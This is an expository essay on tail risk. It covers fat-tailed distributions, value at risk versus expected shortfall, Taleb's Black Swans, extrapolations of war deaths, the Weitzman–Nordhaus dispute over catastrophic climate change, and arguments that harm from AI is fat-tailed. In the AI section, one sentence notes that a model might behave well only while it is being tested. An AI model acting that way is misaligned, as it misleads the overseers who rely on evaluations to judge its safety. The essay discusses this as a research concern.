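# Tail risk: reasoning about rare extreme outcomes in catastrophes and AI

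## Fat tails, expected shortfall and Black Swans

Tail risk is risk that comes mainly from rare outcomes far from the typical one. Pandemics, for example, kill few people in most years, and a handful of outbreaks cause nearly all the pandemic deaths in a century. The term comes from the shape of a probability distribution, the curve that gives the chance of each possible outcome. Ordinary outcomes lie under the hump in the middle, and the long, low stretches at the ends are the tails. Banks and their regulators have long tried to measure tail risk. Researchers also apply the idea to wars and climate damage, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to the harm that AI systems might do. The risk depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as outcomes become more extreme, and distributions differ in this more than most people would guess.

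### Thin and fat tails

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) explains the difference with two pairs of strangers. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, both are probably about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it, and the other is an ordinary person with, say, $1,000.

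Height roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose spread is usually measured in standard deviations, or sigma. The chance that a normal quantity lands more than 3 sigma above its average is 0.00135. The chance that two independent ones both do so is 0.00135², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, while the chance that a single one lands more than 6 sigma above is about 10⁻⁹. Two large deviations are therefore about 1,800 times as likely as one deviation of twice the size, so when normal quantities add up to a very bad total, the cause is nearly always several bad events together.

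The normal distribution is thin-tailed, which means that the probability of extremes falls at least exponentially, by at least some constant factor with each equal step outward. In a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly. The most important fat-tailed family is the power laws, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks roughly as x to the power −α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Taleb gives an example with wealth. If 1 person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, 1 in 250 has more than $2 million and 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million, and the number of people keeps falling by a factor of four each time the threshold doubles, wealth follows a power law with α = 2. Under a normal distribution, doubling the threshold from 2 to 4 sigma divides the probability of exceeding it by about 720, and doubling it again to 8 sigma divides the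 probability by about 50 billion.

The test with two events gives the opposite result under a power law. In the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5, the chance of a value above 10 is about 0.032, so the chance of two such values is 0.001. The chance of a single value above 20 is 0.011, about eleven times as large. For practically every fat-tailed distribution in use, as the threshold rises, the chance that a total exceeds it gets closer to the chance that the largest single part exceeds it, so one event dominates a very large total.

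Market data show something similar. Kurtosis, a common gauge of tail weight, raises every deviation to the fourth power, which magnifies the largest ones. Taleb calculated how much of the kurtosis in market prices came from the largest single observation. The share was about 80% for about 55 years of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, and 94% for 46 years of silver prices. With normal data, it would have been under 1%. The kurtosis of such a series therefore mostly reflects one day, though because of the fourth power, this does not mean that one day produced 80% of investors' losses.

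Some familiar statistics don't exist when α is small. The mean of a Pareto quantity depends on adding up x to the power −α out to infinity, and that sum is finite only if α is above 1. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, involves one more power of x and needs α above 2, so a "5-sigma event" has no meaning at α of 2 or below. You can still compute an average and a standard deviation from a finite set of data, but as more data comes in, the standard deviation never settles if α is 2 or below, and neither does the average if α is 1 or below.

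Writers define "fat-tailed" differently. The broad definition covers any tail that falls more slowly than exponentially. In his book, Taleb reserves the term for power laws and tails thick enough to be indistinguishable from them, but in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) he follows finance practitioners and applies it to any tail thicker than the normal. The choice of definition matters for the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal and is a common model for share prices. The lognormal is fat-tailed under the broad definition, but it is not a power law, and its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

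Taleb's 2018 paper calls the lognormal distribution "neither thin nor fat tailed" because its averages behave like those of a normal distribution when its spread is small and like those of a distribution without a mean when its spread is large. The mathematician Michael Edesess accepts most of Taleb's case about fat tails, but objects in Advisor Perspectives (2024) that a distribution either meets a test of fat-tailedness or does not, whatever its spread. They seem to have different tests in mind. If distributions are classed by how quickly the far tail dies away, the lognormal stays in the same class at every spread, as Edesess expects. Taleb's paper measures how quickly averages of a limited sample settle down, which depends on the spread.

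### Value at risk and expected shortfall

For decades, banks' standard measure of how much they could lose was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a chosen small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in that worst 1% of cases. Unlike VaR, which only marks where the tail begins, ES depends on the size of all the losses beyond that point.

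With thin tails, the choice between VaR and ES hardly matters. If losses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 99% VaR is 2.33 and the ES is 2.67. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and α = 1.5, the VaR is 100 to the power 1/1.5, or 21.5. Pareto losses above any threshold follow another Pareto distribution with the same α and the threshold as its minimum. The mean of a Pareto distribution is its minimum times α/(α−1), so the ES is the VaR times α/(α−1). That factor is 3 here, which makes the ES 64.6.

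| Loss distribution | VaR, 99% | ES, 99% | VaR, 99.9% | ES, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, α = 1.5 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 100 | 300 |

At higher confidence levels, the ratio of ES to VaR approaches 1 for the normal distribution but stays at 3 for the Pareto. With thin tails, a loss that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by only a little, but under a power law the excess tends to grow in proportion to the threshold. This is why Taleb writes that there is no such thing as a typical large deviation. If α is 1 or less, ES is infinite while VaR remains finite.

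Another defect of VaR is that it can make diversification appear to increase risk. The economist Kevin Dowd illustrates this with a pair of options in GlobalCapital's *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss*, but loans can show it too. A bank makes two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of default. At the 95% level, each loan alone has a VaR of 0, because it has a 96% chance of losing nothing. The chance that neither loan defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. That is less than 95%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. By this measure, one bank with both loans carries more risk than two separate banks with one loan each.

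ES falls when one bank pools the loans, as it should. The worst 5% of cases for a single loan consist of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which nothing is lost, for an average loss of 80. Two loans in separate banks therefore have a total ES of 160. If one bank holds both, the worst 5% consist of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, for an average loss of 103, which is less than 160. Mathematicians call this property subadditivity, and Dowd credits Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath with showing that VaR lacks it.

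VaR goes wrong in this way with all-or-nothing losses, such as the loans, and with tails so fat that the mean is infinite. For two independent losses with the same power-law tail, a very large total usually comes from just one of them. The chance that their sum exceeds a high threshold is therefore about twice the chance that a single loss does, and the VaR of the pair is about 2 to the power 1/α times the VaR of one. With α = 1.5 that is 1.6 times, so diversification reduces the measured risk. With α = 0.8, where the mean is infinite, it is 2.4 times, more than the two separate VaRs combined. ES does not help in that case, because it is infinite too.

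The financial crisis of 2007–09 led regulators to address the problem. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, had based its 1996 rules for trading losses on VaR. In 2009 it added a second VaR figure for stressed markets, and in 2016 it published a new framework built on ES, which it revised in 2019. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) says the main reason for the switch to ES was that both VaR figures "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability", which gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk. For example, a contract that loses its seller a large sum once in 200 periods, and nothing otherwise, has a 99% VaR of zero however large the loss.

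The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, requires a bank that uses its own models to compute ES every day at the 97.5% level and calibrate it to the worst twelve months in a record going back at least to 2007. For normal losses, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 and the old 99% VaR is 2.33, so the change of measure would make little difference to a bank with thin-tailed losses. For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, the change raises the figure from 21.5 to 35.1.

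The usual objection to ES is that it is harder to estimate and check than VaR. Dowd grants that VaR is often easier to estimate, but replies that better computers make the difference fairly trivial. Better computers don't fix the shortage of data, though. In 1,000 days of trading, only about ten fall in the worst 1%. To check a VaR figure, a supervisor can count the days when losses exceeded it and see whether there were about ten. To check an ES figure, the supervisor has to average the losses on those ten days, and if the tail is fat, a single day may determine the result. A bank can instead fit a power law and calculate ES from α, but then a modest error in α can change the answer a lot. The factor α/(α−1) is 3 at α = 1.5 and 6 at α = 1.2. ES is the better measure of what a bank wants to know, but it depends on the part of the distribution the bank knows least about.

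### What a sample can show

Fat tails increase the amount of data needed to estimate even a simple average. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean, provided that the mean exists, but it doesn't guarantee how fast. Taleb's 2018 paper compares distributions by how much each extra observation steadies the average. If 30 observations give an acceptable error for normal data, a Student t distribution with α = 3, which has a symmetrical bell shape with power-law tails, needs 120 for the same improvement. A one-sided Pareto with α = 3 needs 543.

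Neither of these distributions is unusual. Analysts commonly find an α of about 3 in financial returns, and both distributions have a finite variance, which many finance papers treat as enough to justify ordinary methods. The tails are fatter under the "80/20" rule, by which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. Its α is about 1.14, and Taleb estimates that the number of observations needed is more than a billion times the number for normally distributed data.

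The sample average also usually falls below the true mean, because very large values are rare and most samples contain too few of them. In an 80/20 distribution, roughly nine observations in ten fall below the mean. One remedy is to estimate α from the larger observations and calculate the mean it implies, which accounts for events too rare to have appeared yet. Taleb calls this the shadow mean, and he and Pasquale Cirillo have applied it to deaths in war.

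A record with no extreme events therefore cannot establish that tails are thin, although a single extreme event can show that they are not. Taleb's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. By his account, at least two of its partners called the loss a "10-sigma event", meaning extraordinary bad luck. Such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a Student t with α = 2 and the same scale. Someone who was 99.9999% sure of the normal model before the loss, with the Student t as the only alternative, should afterwards have given the normal model a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

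The absence of extreme events is much weaker evidence. A run of 100 observations with no event of that size is practically certain under the normal model and has a 61% chance under the Student t, so it shifts the odds towards thin tails by a factor of only 1.6. The more moderate observations also carry some information, and an analyst who understands the process behind the data may have good reasons to believe in thin tails, such as the biological limits on human height.

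### Black Swans

Taleb reached most of his readers through the *Incerto*, a series of books of essays on decisions under uncertainty that includes *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), *The Black Swan* (2007), *Antifragile* (2012) and *Skin in the Game* (2018). *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* belongs to a technical companion series. *The Black Swan* sold more than three million copies, and its title became a common term for almost any nasty surprise.

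Taleb defines the term more narrowly in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the book's prologue. A Black Swan lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and people afterwards make up explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the old European belief that all swans were white, which every sighting supported until travellers found black swans in Australia.

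Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer's expectations. In a footnote added to the prologue in a later edition, Taleb says that the most severe mistake readers make about his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for all observers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* adds the example of a butcher's visit, which is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

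A fat tail, by contrast, is a property of a distribution, and someone who knows the distribution can take it into account. Taleb calls a rare and consequential event a grey swan if it is consistent with a known statistical pattern. His example is the fall of the British pound after the 2016 Brexit referendum. The fall startled most people but fits the power law of the currency's earlier movements quite well. For a trader who used a normal distribution, it was a Black Swan. Fat tails and Black Swans are related only in that fat tails make unexpected events more damaging.

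Readers confused fat tails with Black Swans from the start. A 2007 review in Central Banking treats them as the same thing and quotes a line of Taleb's to that effect, so he may be partly responsible. Taleb rejects another common reading, that rare events are "more frequent" than people think, and says that Black Swans are more consequential instead. He is right about moderate deviations, which fat tails make less frequent, but fat tails make extreme deviations more frequent. A Student t distribution with α = 3, scaled to the same standard deviation as a normal distribution, has about 82% of outcomes within one sigma of the average, against 68% for the normal. But the chance of exceeding 4 sigma on one side is 0.3%, about a hundred times the normal figure. How often someone meets a Black Swan is a separate question, because it depends on what that person had thought of.

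Statisticians were among the sharpest critics of the book. MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* collects extracts from a 2007 exchange in *The American Statistician*, in which R. Lund discusses Taleb's story of a Las Vegas casino whose largest losses had nothing to do with gambling. One of them arose from the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund accepts the point but asks what is being modelled and what the data represent. Leaving out kidnappings does not make a model of gambling losses a bad one. Every model leaves something out, so if events outside a model counted against it, all models would fail, and the idea of the Black Swan would not help in choosing between them.

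Taleb replied in the same issue that his criticism of statistics applies to a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praises its success with measurement errors, gambling theory and thermodynamics, and in uses where a mistake does little harm. He criticizes its use for exposures such as financial derivatives, whose value often depends on the square or cube of some quantity, which magnifies errors about extremes. In the later book he goes further and advises people not to try to predict Black Swans at all, but to examine how their own position would respond to a large shock, which is often easier to determine than the shock's probability.

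An example in the book shows what he means. A contract pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's market move. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the holder gains 2. In another they are 0 on six days and 5 on the last, and the holder loses 18. The average move is the same in both weeks, so a holder who predicted it correctly could still have lost 18 in the second. The holder can see from the formula that the contract is dangerous without knowing the probability of a 5. The reply works well for a contract because its terms state the exposure. The casino owner had no formula for what a kidnapping would cost him. To limit that loss, he would have had to think of the possibility first, or cap his losses from all causes at once.

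## Estimating the worst case: war deaths and climate change

A casino owner can cap his losses without knowing what might cause them, but nobody can cap the losses from war or climate change, so researchers have tried to estimate outcomes worse than any on record. When the tail is fat enough, they get a finite estimate only by setting an upper limit on the loss. War deaths can't exceed the world population, but climate damage has no equally clear limit. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus argued for years about what follows from that.

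### War deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts from 1 to 2015 AD, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Their list also includes mass killings by a few dictatorships, such as Stalin's. To compare eras, they scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War, which killed about 73 million of the 2.3 billion people then alive, counts as 228 million deaths on this scale. The largest entry is the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, which killed about 19% of the world's population, or 1.35 billion people when rescaled.

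The tail of these figures is so fat that their mean looks infinite. That is impossible, because no war can kill more people than exist. But the limit lies so far beyond most of the data that it leaves hardly any trace in them, and an analyst who simply fitted a power law would miss it. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale until the limit lies at infinity, fit the tail there, and convert the result back. If Y is the scaled death toll, H the world population and L the smallest toll under study, the stretched value is

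Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This changes almost nothing for most wars. The figure for the Second World War rises from 228 million to 231 million. The figure for a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, for one that killed 99% it would rise to 33 billion, and for one that killed everyone it would rise to infinity.

Cirillo and Taleb next use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations to larger ones not yet seen. One of its main theorems is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto. They could therefore fit the tail without modeling smaller wars. Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, their fit gives an α of about 0.63, so Z has an infinite mean.

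Historians' death tolls are often unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb randomly resampled their data 100,000 times, and α was 1 or above in fewer than 0.5% of the samples.

Each value of Z corresponds to a real death toll below the world population, so the last step turns the fitted curve into a distribution with a finite mean. This shadow mean is 36.9 million scaled deaths for wars above the threshold, compared with a sample mean of 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the sample mean, and Cirillo and Taleb summarize their result as a shadow mean at least 1.5 times the sample mean. A population limit of 9 billion would raise the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact limit matters little here.

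The assumption that one curve holds up to the limit matters much more. With the fitted parameters, over half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any war on record.

### Has war declined?

Cirillo and Taleb also looked for a trend in the number of large wars since 1500, leaving out earlier centuries because too many conflicts are missing from the records. If large wars break out at random at a constant rate, the gaps between them should follow an exponential distribution, and periods of equal length should have similar numbers of wars. The data fit both predictions, and they concluded that humanity has been as violent as usual over the past 500 years.

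This contradicts the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined. Part of his evidence is the "Long Peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that naturally follows a very large event. Wars with more than 5 million deaths (unscaled) have come 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, a gap of 60 years or more has a 52% probability, so a gap of that length is little evidence that violence has declined.

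The blog post *No peace in our time?* objects that a larger population should have more such wars if the risk per person stays the same. On the scaled figures, wars with more than 10 million deaths come every 52 years on average. The post finds none since the Second World War, unless one accepts the highest estimate for Korea. At a constant rate, the probability of no such war from 1945 to 2015 would be about 26%, so the gap is only weak evidence of a decline. As the post says, this doesn't establish the Long Peace, but Cirillo and Taleb haven't disproved it either. They come close to agreeing when they write that the data favour neither a structural change nor its absence, which is a weaker claim than "as violent as usual".

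In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker says the attack surprised him because his chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, then spends a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. The two men seem to agree on most of the statistics. The record of large wars is too short to show whether the Long Peace is real, so evidence for it will have to come from its causes. The economist Michael Spagat adds that much of Pinker's book would stand even if the claim about war fell, because it covers many other kinds of violence.

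### From large wars to extinction

Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies that about 1 in 1,400 wars above the threshold would kill at least 99% of humanity, though they do not estimate the risk of extinction itself. Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) shows how unstable such extrapolations are. Grilo used Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 to calculate the share of humanity that conflicts killed each year, then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail.

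| Years in the fit | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Worst 48% of years | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Years with at least about 0.1% of humanity killed | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 32 years | about 1 in 110 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 14 million. Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years. Across these fits, the median annual chance of extinction was zero and the 95th percentile was about 5%. The generalized Pareto gave 0.035%. He rightly rejects the 5% figure, because at that rate humanity would have had about a 4 in 100 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

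Grilo trusts the fits to the most extreme years and concludes that extinction through conflict is astronomically unlikely, at least before considering specific weapons. He reasons that the far end of the tail matters most for extinction, and he thinks 32 data points are enough. But each point is a year, and one long war can supply many of them. The catalogue also misses most deaths from early wars. Grilo corrects for this using Brecke's estimates of how many are missing, which Brecke himself called little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies the recorded deaths of the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) by 11 or 12, so the worst years fall in that war instead of the two world wars.

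The estimates drop sharply because the tail falls steeply once annual deaths pass 0.1% of humanity. The world population, which deaths cannot exceed, is too distant a limit to explain this fall, although Grilo says the limit makes such a fall expected. No year in his data exceeds 1%, and Cirillo and Taleb's formula would raise a toll of 1% only to 1.005%.

The largest events might also follow a different law from the rest. Statisticians call such outliers "dragon kings", and a nuclear war could be one. Grilo answers that the unseen part of the tail could just as well be steeper, which would make extreme wars rarer, and that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those years. A useful estimate has to explain how a war could kill everyone, and people disagree widely about that too. Grilo estimates the annual probability of human extinction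 from nuclear war at about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while he puts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate at about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### The dismal theorem

For climate change, the record contains no comparable events to extrapolate from. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this ignorance itself produces a fat tail. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution whose spread has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. Because no finite amount of data can rule out a very large spread, a prediction has to average over many normal curves, some of them very wide. The result is a fat-tailed Student t distribution. More data increases its α, but the tail remains fat.

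The second ingredient is risk aversion, η. In the usual economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth c to the power −η to someone who consumes c. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half of today's level, and 10,000 times as much to someone who consumes 1% of it.

If the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail with α = 5, a fall to 0.1% of today's consumption is less likely than a fall to 1% by a factor of 7.6, because it is 1.5 times as large in logarithms and 1.5⁵ is 7.6. But an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much after the larger fall. The next tenfold fall cuts the probability by a factor of only 4.2 and again multiplies the value by 100. The sum of probability times value therefore grows without limit, and the amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman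 called this result the dismal theorem.

He did not think society should pay an infinite price, so he set a floor under consumption, which he derived from the value people place on avoiding death. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, a typical estimate for one life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the survival of civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1%. In the example above, moving the floor from 1% to 0.1% makes outcomes at the floor count about 13 times as much. The resulting price is finite, but it depends heavily on the floor, and nobody knows what the floor should be.

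Weitzman's inputs were a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and took them to imply a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then added the effect of carbon that warming might release from permafrost and other stores, which raised the two figures to 11.5°C and 22.6°C, and rounded down. He called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

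### Nordhaus's critique

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows this with a simpler model. Suppose the probability density of consumption c behaves like c^k near zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. For η above 1, utility behaves like −c^(1−η). The product of the two behaves like −c^(k+1−η), and its integral down to zero is finite only if

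k + 2 − η > 0

With k = 1.5 and η = 2, the left side is 1.5 and expected utility is finite. With k = 1 and η = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and expected utility is minus infinity. So fat tails alone are not enough to produce the dismal result.

The model is less damaging to Weitzman's argument than it looks, because Nordhaus applies the power law to consumption, while Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption. In Weitzman's version, the density near zero behaves roughly like 1/c (k = −1), so the condition fails for every η above 1. Nordhaus mentions this difference but sees little reason to accept Weitzman's particular distribution. Most of what scientists know about the climate also comes from physics rather than the kind of sampling in Weitzman's model.

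Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the probability of an impact is 10^−1,000,000. This is a good reason to reject infinite losses, but Weitzman (2009) had already answered that kind of objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He concedes that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on how one does it. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same type of utility function in his own climate model.

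The 2010 draft sorts problems into three classes, which Nordhaus illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners first consider only earthquakes likely to occur once a century, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then take rarer and rarer earthquakes into account. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, the problem has weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and beyond, the problem has strong tail dominance, and no best policy exists. The dismal theorem describes a case of strong tail dominance.

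A loss and a policy against it can fall into different classes. For example, the worst asteroids might dominate the expected loss but have no bearing on what to do if no policy could stop them. The published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

Nordhaus also challenged the inputs. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies, which gives a small, noisy study as much weight as a precise one. One study had an infinite 95th percentile, which would have made the average infinite if Weitzman had not replaced it with 8.2°C. Weitzman replied that the studies were mostly different models, not repeated samples from the same one, and that even a 2% chance of more than 10°C would be enough for his argument.

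Later evidence has lowered the inputs by more than that exchange did. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. Weitzman had given about the same chance to a sensitivity above 7°C. His adjustment for carbon releases raises the 7°C figure to 11.5°C and the 5°C figure to 6.9°C.

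Distributions that agree over a narrower range can still differ greatly in the tail beyond it. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a Pareto and a normal distribution that both give a 50% chance of warming above 3°C and a 15% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The Pareto gives a 1.4% chance of warming above 10°C, 20,000 times the normal distribution's 0.00007%.

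Nordhaus proposed cutting off the tail at about 12°C, based on 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide data from an Antarctic ice core. Weitzman responds to any such limit that the damage at those temperatures is also unknown. He points out that in the model Nordhaus used in 2008, 10°C of warming reduces world output by only 19%. Nordhaus, however, never meant its damage formula to apply at such temperatures.

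Nordhaus looked for evidence on extreme losses in falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated an α of 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an α of 3, expected utility would be infinite only if η were 4 or more, which he considers higher than people's normal risk aversion. With an α of 2.4, an η of 3.4 would be enough. These falls were also in single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, and that help would not be available in a global collapse.

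### Tests in climate models

Researchers have also tested whether large climate models produce the dismal result. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into one such model and found that estimates of welfare depend strongly on the tail, although how the model discounts future welfare can still matter. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran DICE, PAGE and FUND 100,000 times each with randomly drawn parameters. They measured the tail of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. If α is below 1, this cost has no finite mean and the dismal theorem holds. The table gives their estimates of α for η = 1 and three rates of time preference, the rate at which a model discounts welfare simply because it comes later.

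| Model | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

The differences come largely from how the models represent damage. Nordhaus's DICE model treats damage as a fraction of output. FUND subtracts it from consumption, so a large enough loss can reduce consumption to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its uncertain parameters have fixed maximum values, which thin the tail. The test therefore shows which assumptions lead to the dismal result, but not which of them are true of the climate.

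Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The α for these estimates was about 1.2, but it was too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. Anthoff and Tol say that the discount rates in recent official US estimates do not produce the problematic kind of tail. But for FUND with a constant discount rate of 2.5% a year, five of their methods give values of α from 0.88 to 1.05, so even at that rate it is unclear whether the average exists.

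## The argument that harm from AI is fat-tailed

Historians can list wars, and economists can run a climate model 100,000 times. Nobody has a comparable record or model of AI catastrophes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. People who say that harm from AI is fat-tailed therefore argue mainly from how the harm would arise. Their argument has four steps:

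1. AI harm can spread or compound, so its distribution has a fat tail.
2. The worst cases therefore account for most of the expected harm.
3. A record without disasters is weak evidence that AI is safe.
4. Some of the worst outcomes are irreversible, so nobody could learn from them and do better next time.

### From spreading harm to a fat tail

*Tail Events and Black Swans*, a page on an AI safety textbook's website, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can rarely attack many people at once, so the number of victims depends on all the attacks together. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the burnt area.

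Spreading can produce a power law. Suppose a computer worm doubles the number of machines it infects every hour, and each hour there is a 50% chance that someone stops it first. The chance that it doubles ten times, growing 1,024-fold, is 1 in 1,024. Each further doubling halves the chance, so the tail exponent α is 1. If defenders had a 75% chance of stopping the worm each hour, α would be 2. The result depends on that chance staying the same as the worm grows. If larger outbreaks attract more defenders, the tail is thinner.

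Some AI harms could plausibly grow like this, such as a cyberattack that spreads by itself or a pathogen designed with AI. The case is weaker for harms from a flaw in a model that millions of people use. The flaw can affect all of them, but that does not by itself create a fat tail. If a million copies fail together at a cost of $100 each, the loss is large, but it cannot exceed $100 million.

In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb told Joseph Walker that one should presume fat tails unless something in the process limits the extremes, and he gave pandemics and prices as examples of processes without such limits. Applied to AI, this rule would justify caution until someone found a limit, but we couldn't use it to estimate α or how much of the expected harm lies in the tail.

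Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the argument to alignment, the attempt to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. He writes that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but that in alignment the remaining 0.1% could hide an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse. A good average is also weak evidence because a model might behave well only while people are testing it. Navaie compares alignment with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he doesn't propose that number for AI, which lacks the data to support one.

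However, Navaie assumes that the harm is fat-tailed, and a failure rate cannot show that it is. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, always at a cost of $10, has no fat tail. A 0.1% failure rate is alarming only if some failures could be enormously worse than others.

The warning about clean records also assumes that small and large failures have different causes. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fire insurer whose expected loss is infinite. The insurer prevents the $5 million fires that happen about once a year, and later the $25 million fires that happen about once a decade. That removes 95% of all fires, but the rarest ones have different causes, so the expected loss is still infinite. The insurer has also lost the smaller fires that served as warnings. A commenter replies that the insurer can't lose more than the value of every building it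 covers, so its expected loss is finite and it may even make a profit. Even so, fixing frequent failures could leave the rare ones untouched if their causes differ, and nobody can tell from the shape of a curve whether they do for AI.

Some writers borrow only Taleb's vocabulary. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses "black swans" as another name for catastrophic tail events and cites the COVID-19 pandemic to show the harm that overlooking them can do. In Taleb's sense, a harm that researchers already expect is not a Black Swan for them, however severe.

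### Perrier's threshold model

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the fat tail. His model has a quantity r that fluctuates at random. He leaves open whether r stands for computing power, a system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on it. As long as r is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above that value, the system moves to a new state and causes a loss. Following catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt change, Perrier assumes that the new state depends on a power of d, the amount by which r exceeds the critical value. This power can be negative or positive, and the model behaves very differently in the two cases.

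With a negative power, the loss might be 1/d, where d is the excess of r over the threshold. A loss above 100 then requires d below 0.01, and a loss above 200 requires d below 0.005. If all values of r just above the threshold are about equally likely, the larger loss is half as likely, so the loss follows a power law with α = 1. This derives a fat tail without assuming one, because r itself can be thin-tailed. But it also implies that barely crossing the threshold does the most damage and that going further past it reduces the damage, which would be strange if r were computing power or the strength of an attack.

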